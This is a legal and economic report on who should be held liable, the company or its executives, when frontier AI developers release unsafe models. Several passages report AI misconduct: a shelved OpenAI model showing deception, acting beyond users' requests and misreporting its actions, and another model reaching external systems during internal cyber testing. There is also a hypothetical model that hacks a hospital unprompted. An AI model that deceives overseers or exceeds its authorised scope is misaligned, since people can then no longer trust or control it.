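# Individual versus corporate accountability for safety failures at frontier AI developers

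## Who decides to release a frontier model, and whom the law can reach

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies regularly make deployment decisions, which are decisions to release a model to the public or run it inside the company. In this report, a safety failure means serious harm, or a near miss, that the developer could have prevented with reasonable precautions.

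After a safety failure, the law can make the company pay, punish the executives who made the decision, or punish a manager whom the company named in advance as responsible. It can also penalize no one, and it can protect employees who report the danger. Banking, industrial safety, medicine and aviation have all had to settle who should answer for dangerous decisions, and their experience can help show which allocation of blame best deters developers from deploying unsafe models. The answer also depends on how these companies make decisions and what the law already requires of them.

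### From test results to a final decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company handles risks of severe harm. Staff first run automated tests on every frontier model the company plans to release, covering biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. A model has High capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

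If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The committee can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones.

OpenAI's advisory committee can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, ordinarily makes the final "go/no-go" decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the committee's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the committee's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

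At Anthropic, under its Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final determination about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If they decide to go ahead, they tell the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before acting. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework names no individual. It leaves approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gives several internal councils as examples. An investigator looking for the person who decided would therefore start with one person at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and those who attended a committee meeting at Google DeepMind.

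It can be as hard to establish who assesses a model's risks as who makes the final decision to release it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the team that assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI still exists. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded it in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

A model can do damage before any customer uses it, so internal use needs separate attention. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) even when only the company's staff use them, provided they substantially advance the capability frontier. It also requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal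 cyber testing. The company then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing a new version of the framework. By November 2026, OpenAI was treating internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A public release has a launch date and a formal sign-off, but internal use can grow out of many small permissions, such as network access for one experiment or a longer run without supervision. The person who grants each permission may not see it as a deployment decision.

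### A release that OpenAI stopped

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting the actions it had taken.

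Deception is not one of the three capabilities that OpenAI's framework tracks, but it affects whether safeguards are good enough. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This meant that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Part of the argument for releasing such a dangerous model may be that it shows very few signs of deception or scheming. If the new version had similar hacking ability, the test results would have weakened that argument.

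The episode shows that a frontier developer can stop a launch late and at some cost. It is much weaker evidence of legal deterrence, since a company may hold back a model to protect its customers or reputation without considering penalties. It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but under the framework it belonged to the chief executive or a designated person. If OpenAI had released the model and harm had followed, that difference would have mattered a great deal, because a court would have wanted to know what Jain's team recommended, who read the recommendation, and what that person did next.

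### Civil, regulatory and criminal liability

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model sometimes breaks into computers without being instructed to. The developer releases it anyway, and the model shuts down a hospital's network.

The hospital can sue the developer for compensation, which is civil liability. It would usually claim negligence, meaning that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused the loss. Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, only that the developer's activity or product caused the harm in a way the rule covers. The court would then not have to decide what a careful AI company would have done, which is hard in a field with few settled standards.

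Under regulatory liability, a developer answers to the state. A regulator or attorney general seeks a penalty because the developer broke a rule, for example by failing to file a report, often without having to prove that anyone was harmed. American statutes call many of these payments "civil penalties", which can be confusing because they do not compensate anyone.

Criminal liability carries the heaviest consequences and the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. An executive acted with intent if they wanted the hospital attacked, with knowledge if they were practically certain it would be, and with recklessness if they saw a serious risk of it and unjustifiably took that risk anyway. An executive who should have noticed the risk but didn't was negligent, which is not enough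 for most serious crimes.

A company is a legal person separate from the people who work for it, so each of these forms of liability can fall on the company, on an individual, or on both. When a company is fined, the loss falls on its shareholders, most of whom had no part in the decision. Only an individual can be imprisoned, and an individual can also lose savings or a career. But a prosecutor who charges an individual normally has to show what that person did and knew, so a company's guilt does not by itself make its chief executive guilty.

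### What the frontier AI laws require

California passed the first of the state laws discussed here, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

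A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects certain employees who report danger.

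The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use triggers no public report. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The public will not see those summaries. An earlier draft would have required public disclosure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before enactment. Legislators removed that requirement and the one for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

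The $1 million is the maximum penalty per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For the largest developers it is a negligible share of revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up.

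Releasing a dangerous model is not on that list. It becomes a violation only if the developer has promised in its framework not to do it, which gives developers some reason to promise less. OpenAI has made such a promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to satisfy SB 53. It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company itself judges what level is acceptable. The document refers readers to the separate Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. If a chief executive ignored the steps in the Preparedness Framework, the Attorney General would first have to argue that those steps are part of the framework that SB 53 enforces.

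New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's approach. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Starting January 1, 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or that make false statements.

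The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only after finding that the company itself acted intentionally or negligently.

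None of these three laws sets a penalty for an executive or employee over a deployment decision. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as "a person" who trains a frontier model, and the EU definition of a provider also includes natural persons, so somebody who trained a frontier model alone could in theory fall within either. But an executive who works for a developer is not the developer, and the penalty clauses apply only to the developer. OpenAI likewise assigns responsibility to companies in its governance framework, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice.

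California's SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under existing law, so an executive who lied to investors or knowingly caused a death could face the same charges as anyone else. Federal law could override the act, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

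### The problem of many hands

Leaving individuals out of these statutes may matter even if ordinary law can already reach an executive. Ordinary law depends on finding a person at fault, and a large organisation can do serious harm without any one person being at fault. The political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials.

This could arise in the process that OpenAI describes. An engineer might suspect that a test understates what a model can do and mention it in a message to a colleague, but have no say over the release. The colleague leaves the doubt out of the Capabilities Report. The advisory committee sees a reassuring score and recommends deployment, and the chief executive follows the recommendation. The model then causes a disaster of the kind the test was supposed to rule out. The chief executive could have stopped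 the release but did not know of the danger, and so was not reckless. The engineer suspected the danger but had no power to stop the release. The colleague may have been careless, but a prosecutor would struggle to hold them responsible for the disaster because of one omitted sentence. The staff together had the knowledge and power to prevent the disaster, but no individual had enough of both.

Government officials and competitors can also make it less clear who is responsible for a release. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). An executive whose staggered release went wrong might well blame the officials involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably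 dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. An executive who relied on that clause could argue that the rival had already created most of the danger.

OpenAI has committed to documenting its advisory committee's decisions and reasoning. If the committee advised against a release in writing and the chief executive went ahead, the record would show that the chief executive knew of the danger and had the power to prevent it. It would be harder to hold the chief executive accountable if he or she had chosen the committee, accepted its favourable advice and never asked how good the tests were.

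## When it matters whether the company or the person is punished

A chief executive deciding whether to release a model compares, at least roughly, what the release would bring with what it might cost. Economists build their theory of deterrence on that comparison. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and resources in some other way. A penalty therefore deters when its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain:

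penalty × probability of punishment > gain from the offence

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a company that could gain $1 million from a crime with a 25% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed $4 million to deter the company.

In principle, a state could save money on enforcement by catching very few offenders and fining them enormous sums. For people who are indifferent to risk, halving the chance of punishment and doubling its size leaves the expected penalty, and so the deterrent, unchanged. But nobody can pay more than they have, and many offenders seem to care more about the chance of punishment than its size. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary, in which the probability of punishment usually had the larger effect.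 Executives may respond differently. Frontier developers make release decisions in small groups, and Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks when deciding in small groups than alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties.

### Why it might make no difference

A company and its staff can agree on who bears a loss. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, asks why it should then matter how the law divides liability between them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't matter.

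Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm, and the company must pay for all of it whether or not anyone was careless. The company also pays for its employees' care, since people who have to work harder at safety want higher wages. It therefore wants the level of care that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is also the best level for society. The company can get this level of care with a contract that takes $1 million from the responsible employee if there is an accident, so that the employee weighs the full harm when deciding how careful to be.

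If the state instead fines the employee $300,000 and the company $700,000, the company can reduce the amount it deducts from the employee to $700,000. The employee still loses $1 million in an accident, so takes the same care for the same wage. The company recovers the $700,000 it pays, which leaves it where it was before. If the state fined the employee the whole $1 million, the company would deduct nothing, and the outcome would again be the same.

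This result holds only if the company pays for all the harm, cares about its long-run profits, and can discipline its staff as severely as the state can. Frontier developers may meet none of these conditions.

### Employees who cannot pay

An employee with few assets cannot lose $1 million. Polinsky and Shavell work through one such case, in which the job is worth $50,000 a year, and proper care costs $1,000 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident. They calculate that an employee with less than $939,000 that the company could collect takes too little care, even though the company pays for every accident and is doing all it can to prevent them.

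Their main example shows how this happens. An accident would cost $500,000, and an employee can cut its probability from 4% to 1% by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. Taking care is clearly worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $15,000. But after an accident, the company can take away at most the employee's pay of about $32,000. Reducing the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth only about $970 to the employee, who therefore doesn't take care.

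If the state can collect a further $100,000 from the employee, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to the employee, who now does so. The company must pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $37,000, provided the state subtracts the employee's fine from what the company owes.

Punishing individuals helps when the state can do something the company cannot, such as imprison them or threaten them with jail until they find the money to pay a fine. A company can usually do little worse than fire someone, and a person with other job offers may not mind that much. Employees' limited wealth is not enough by itself to make it matter whom the law punishes, because fining them adds nothing if the state can take no more from them than the company can.

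Polinsky and Shavell argue against using larger corporate fines to address employee carelessness. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes already has a full incentive to control its staff, and a larger fine generally makes its products too expensive without making them safer. They allow an exception where the company might escape liability, in which case the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay.

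### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that people generally accept that this encourages excessive risk-taking. Any harm beyond the company's value falls on victims or taxpayers, so the company has no financial reason to avoid it.

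A low chance of detection makes this worse. Coffee describes a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of being caught. To deter the crime, the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million, which the company does not have. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". It also weakens control inside the company, since managers have little reason to police their staff when the company will never bear the full penalty.

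Coffee's preferred remedy is to make the company issue new shares to a fund for crime victims. A company's shares are usually worth far more than its cash, so the state could impose a larger penalty. Shareholders would bear the cost, with less risk to workers' jobs. The penalty still could not exceed the value of the company.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages cannot give a company enough reason to avoid a harm larger than its capitalization. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. An AI developer worth $1 trillion that caused a disaster of that size could pay only one-sixteenth of the cost.

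### Managers who have different things at stake

Even a company that can pay a penalty may employ managers who are willing to put it at risk. Coffee observes that managers have shorter time horizons than their companies. An executive hoping for a promotion may want a record profit this year and may leave before the damage appears. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, add that pay based on short-run profits encourages wrongdoing, particularly if managers are less likely than the company to be punished. Pay based on long-run profits reduces the problem, because a later penalty against the company would lower those profits.

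Coffee imagines a manager who can win an important contract only by paying a bribe. The manager regards a criminal conviction as three times as bad as being fired, but thinks there is only a 25% chance of being convicted for the bribe and a 75% chance of being fired if the contract falls through. The expected losses are therefore equal. If conviction becomes any less likely, paying the bribe is the safer choice for the manager, even if it is a terrible one for the company.

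In theory the company could punish such behaviour itself. Coffee found little sign that large companies punished senior people, and the case studies he cites suggest that they rarely fired convicted executives, even those who went to prison. He thought most corporate crime came from lower and middle managers under pressure from above. But if the chief executive makes the final decision on a frontier release, as OpenAI's framework provides, only the board can discipline the person responsible, and it may be reluctant to punish a chief executive for a release that made money.

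### Companies that would rather not know

Corporate liability can discourage companies from watching their own staff, although it is meant to encourage them. Arlen identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), and Kraakman summarises it. A company that looks for wrongdoing deters some of it, but also creates evidence about the rest, which makes the company itself more likely to be punished.

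Suppose a company expects ten violations, each with a 10% chance of discovery, so it expects to pay one penalty. An internal audit would prevent two of the violations but raise the chance of discovery for the other eight to 50%. The company would then expect to pay four penalties. If it cares only about its own costs, it will not do the audit, even though the audit would reduce the harm.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make wrongdoing harder, such as a lock on a cabinet, from measures that make it easier to discover, such as monitoring and investigation. Making a company pay for all harm works well for the first kind. For the second, they favour penalizing a company that fails in a specific duty to monitor, investigate or report, because a company that does its duty then risks less by uncovering wrongdoing. Hamdani and Klement likewise argue that very harsh penalties on professional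 firms, such as accountancies, can discourage monitoring within them.

Van der Merwe and colleagues expect the same problem at AI companies. A developer might avoid investigating or documenting a model's risks in case a plaintiff uses the record to prove negligence. This would be particularly damaging in AI because outsiders depend heavily on developers' own tests to learn what a model can do.

### A worked example

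In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model ready for release. Releasing it now carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cost other people $50 billion. If the developer first runs a legally required test and fixes what the test finds, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the delay costs the company $600 million.

Delay would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $250 million. It saves $750 million for $600 million, so it is worth making.

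The company, however, has only $20 billion to lose. Delay would cost its owners $600 million but reduce their expected loss by only $300 million, from $400 million to $100 million, so the company releases the model. A court could order it to pay the full $50 billion, or ten times that, without changing the calculation. The company would choose to delay only if it had more than $40 billion to lose.

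A richer company would choose better here, but could still spend far too little to avoid a larger disaster. If the accident would cost $16 trillion, cutting its probability by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $240 billion to society. A company worth $1 trillion would pay at most $15 billion for that reduction.

Suppose the chief executive will gain $40 million in pay and shares if the company releases on time, and the law punishes the chief executive after every accident. Delay reduces the chance of punishment by only 1.5 percentage points, so the punishment deters an on-time release only if the chief executive considers it worse than losing about $2.7 billion ($40 million divided by 0.015). If only half of accidents led to punishment, the figure would be about $5.3 billion.

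The law could instead penalize the chief executive for skipping the test, whether or not an accident follows. The penalty would need to exceed about $133 million if regulators detect 30% of skipped tests, or about $44 million if they detect 90%. The table compares these penalties with the losses the company would have to face.

| What triggers the penalty | Needed to deter the chief executive | Needed to deter the company |
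|---|---|---|
| Any accident | $2.7 billion | $40 billion |
| An accident after a skipped test | $2 billion | $30 billion |
| A skipped test, detected 30% of the time | $133 million | $1 billion |
| A skipped test, detected 90% of the time | $44 million | $330 million |

The second row reflects Polinsky and Shavell's argument that employees should be punished only if they were negligent. An executive who runs the test then faces no penalty, which gives a stronger incentive to run it than if a penalty might still follow. This rule helps, but almost no one could pay $2 billion. In the last two rows, the company's figure is a fine on top of what it would already lose in an accident. The fine has to cover the $300 million difference between what delay costs the company and what delay saves it.

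Penalizing the skipped test instead of the accident makes a much bigger difference than penalizing the chief executive instead of the company. A company with $20 billion can pay a $1 billion fine, so the possibility that AI companies are judgment-proof is a good argument for penalizing skipped precautions but a weaker one for punishing individuals. In this example, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be about 300 times too small even if every skipped test were detected. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would reach $330 million for a company with turnover of about $11 billion.

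Fining the company may still not deter the chief executive, who keeps the $40 million unless the board takes it back. If the board won't, penalizing the chief executive personally adds a deterrent that a fine on the company does not.

A penalty for skipping a test also deters executives who underestimate the risk of an accident, because it does not depend on how likely they think an accident is. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge their models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. A chief executive who thought that delaying release for the test would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points would not be deterred by an accident penalty below $40 billion.

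A rule that requires a test is difficult to write because somebody has to decide which one. A chief executive could obey the rule by running an outdated test that makes nobody safer. Arlen and Kraakman prefer liability for harm where the company knows more than the government about how to prevent it, because the company can then choose the best precautions itself. Keeping liability for accidents alongside the rules makes sense because it gives developers a reason to look for dangers that the rules missed.

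### Clawback, bans and prison

Penalties on individuals differ in how much they can take away. Under a clawback, the company recovers pay it has already given. If it recovers the $40 million only when regulators detect a skipped test, then at 30% detection the chief executive expects to lose $12 million and keep $28 million. Even at 90% detection, skipping the test pays. If the company recovers the money only after an accident, the expected loss is $800,000. To deter the executive, a clawback has to take more than the gain from this one release, for example by cancelling several years of shares the executive has not yet received.

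A ban from the industry takes away future earnings. For someone who could earn $40 million a year only by running an AI company, a ban of about three and a half years would be worse than a $133 million fine. Dismissal is a weak threat because the person can find another job in the industry, and a ban prevents that. But a ban would matter much less to someone about to retire or already very rich.

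A person's wealth limits the use of prison as a punishment less than it limits the use of fines. Becker treats a prison sentence as equivalent to a sum of money, made up of lost earnings and the value the person places on freedom. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) regard prison as a second-best option when a person's assets are too small for fines to work. A few heads of AI companies, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, could pay a fine of $2.7 billion. Most executives could not, but many would presumably give up a great deal of money to avoid a year in prison.

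Prison is expensive for society, but Polinsky and Shavell argue that if executives face it only for negligence, most will take care and the state will rarely have to imprison anyone. This depends on courts judging negligence correctly. An executive who fears a mistaken conviction may become too cautious or avoid useful work altogether.

Criminal punishment is also harder to impose. If prosecutors had to prove that the chief executive knowingly skipped the test, the chance of punishment might fall from 30% to 5%. The sentence would then have to be as bad as losing $800 million to deter the executive. A smaller civil penalty that regulators could impose reliably might deter more, as long as no insurer or employer paid it for the executive.

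Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 90% cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by two-thirds, for both the company and the chief executive. Penalties can therefore be much less severe if there are inspectors, mandatory records and employees willing to report a skipped test. All these figures assume that people weigh the expected penalty against the gain from breaking the rules. How far real executives respond to personal penalties is a separate empirical question.

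### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a different solution to the judgment-proof problem. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which guaranty associations cover claims when a member becomes insolvent. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

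The proposal would leave more money for victims and give developers a reason to watch one another, share safety techniques and agree on common standards. In the invented example, rivals would owe $30 billion after an accident, and the delay would reduce their expected bill by $450 million. The developer would need only $300 million to compensate it for the delay, so in principle its rivals could pay it to wait and everyone would be better off. They would first have to find out that it was about to skip the test, agree on who should pay, and avoid breaking competition law. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption.

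The main objection to making rivals pay is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest reply is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He adds that moral hazard already exists under ordinary liability, where the public bears the cost. Competitors would at least be in a better position than the public to do something about it.

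The reply is sound but limited. In the example, the developer would still lose its entire $20 billion, so it would be no more or less careful than before, and any improvement would have to come from its rivals. Friedman also considers making rivals pay earlier, to avoid destroying a developer that is doing valuable safety work. He would limit the extra moral hazard by charging riskier companies more and treating the payments as loans. But computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size, so two companies of the same size would owe the same amount even if only one had run its safety tests.

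Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also have little effect if courts rarely found developers liable. It would not directly affect the chief executive, who would still gain $40 million from releasing on time.

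## The case for punishing the company

Safety failures often start with ordinary management choices. A company sets a launch date that leaves a week for testing, gives its testers too little computing time, or has a process in which an engineer's doubts never reach the person who decides. Unlike most of its employees, the company can change all of these. It will probably still exist in five years, but the executive who set the launch date may have left by then.

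The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. But the captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and managers ashore had dismissed requests from the company's captains for a warning light. Punishing the crewman would have done little to make the next voyage safer, whereas a warning light would have helped a lot, and installing one was up to the company.

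The company also holds the evidence. Outsiders cannot see an AI developer's internal messages or the early drafts of a safety report, so a prosecutor charging one person has to establish what that person knew from records the company controls. If prosecutors can charge the company, they do not always have to identify the responsible person first, and the company has a reason to hand over the records if it hopes for leniency.

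### How a company becomes guilty

American federal law makes it fairly easy to convict a company. Under respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An assistant traffic manager had secretly refunded part of the published price for carrying sugar to a large refiner, which was a federal crime. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court replied that corporations by then did most of the country's business, and that the law could not control them if they were immune from prosecution. The railroad had to pay $108,000 and the manager $6,000.

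Some courts also add together what different employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, reasoning that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) describes a similar idea in American civil cases, called "collective scienter". Combining employees' knowledge partly solves the problem of many hands. If an engineer suspects that a test understates what a model can do, and the chief executive knows that the release depends on that test, then under this approach the company knows both. Courts have been less willing to establish a company's intent this way.

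English law was much narrower for most of the twentieth century. A company could be guilty of a crime that required a guilty mind only if the person at fault was part of its "directing mind", which meant the directors and a few others at the top. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco over a misleading price advertisement because the manager at fault ran only one shop. In 2018 the High Court held that even the chief executive and finance director of Barclays were not its directing mind for a fundraising deal, because the board had kept the final say. OpenAI could have made much the same argument under this test, because its board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model.

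The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the test for holding companies guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits such an offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the business. A frontier developer's head of safety would probably qualify. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included a clause extending the test to every criminal offence. By August 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) was describing the senior manager test as the position in English law, without limiting it to economic crime.

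Prosecutors charged the *Herald*'s operator with manslaughter, but the case collapsed in 1990 because they could not show that anyone senior enough had been grossly negligent. Parliament later passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury consider how the organisation as a whole managed its activities. The prosecution must prove that the way the organisation managed them caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected, and that senior management played a substantial part in the failure. It does not have to prove that any one manager was guilty alone. The first company convicted, in 2011, had only eight employees. Senior management's role is easier to prove in a company that small than in one with several layers of managers and committees.

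Britain has also created failure-to-prevent offences, covering bribery since 2010, the facilitation of tax evasion since 2017 and fraud under the 2023 act. For fraud, the prosecution must prove that someone associated with a large organisation, such as an employee or agent, committed fraud intending to benefit it, but not that any director knew. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, so the trial is mostly about its precautions.

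### When a model does the damage

Suppose again that a developer releases a model after its own tests showed that the model sometimes breaks into computers, and the model shuts down a hospital's network. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Nobody at the developer did that, because knowing that a model might attack some computer is different from intending it to attack this one. The model is not an employee, and the law treats it as software, which cannot have mens rea. There is therefore no employee's crime to attribute to the company under respondeat superior. The British fraud offence would not apply either, because nobody committed fraud. If a patient died, corporate manslaughter might apply, since it concerns how the company managed its activities.

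Krook (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a real case in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police later arrested him on royal grounds, where he was carrying a crossbow. A human friend who said the same thing could have been guilty as an accessory, because English courts accept even slight encouragement. But an accessory must also intend to encourage or assist the crime. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason Chail acted, but did not focus on whether the company behind it was liable.

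Petrin thinks situations where nobody is accountable are possible but rare. Someone can usually trace the harm to a company's failure in design, testing, warnings or supervision, and courts have been willing to do so in civil cases. A Canadian tribunal, for instance, held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. He sees two gaps: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require a specific intent or knowledge that no one at the company had. Since most serious crimes require mens rea, the gap is much wider in criminal law than in civil law.

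### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people and wounded six. His prosecutors had read the accused gunman Phoenix Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026), Ikner asked when the campus was busiest and how many victims it takes to get media attention.

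Florida's theory is that OpenAI may have aided and abetted the attack. State law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as being as responsible as the person who commits it. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). But ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI or someone who worked there aided the crime. Florida law generally requires an aider to intend the crime, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

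Investigators subpoenaed two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisational charts and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying they would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Such records might show that the company was careless about threats, which is far less than intent to murder. They would better support a manslaughter charge, since Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by culpable negligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI's negligence caused the deaths, and Uthmeier acknowledged he was unsure whether the company was criminally liable.

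OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible. It also said it had shared information about the suspect's account with police after the attack. In civil suits over the same shooting, the company has argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed partly on the basis that another chatbot app, Character AI, could be a product (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). That ruling helps people suing for compensation, but it does not establish the intent that a murder charge requires.

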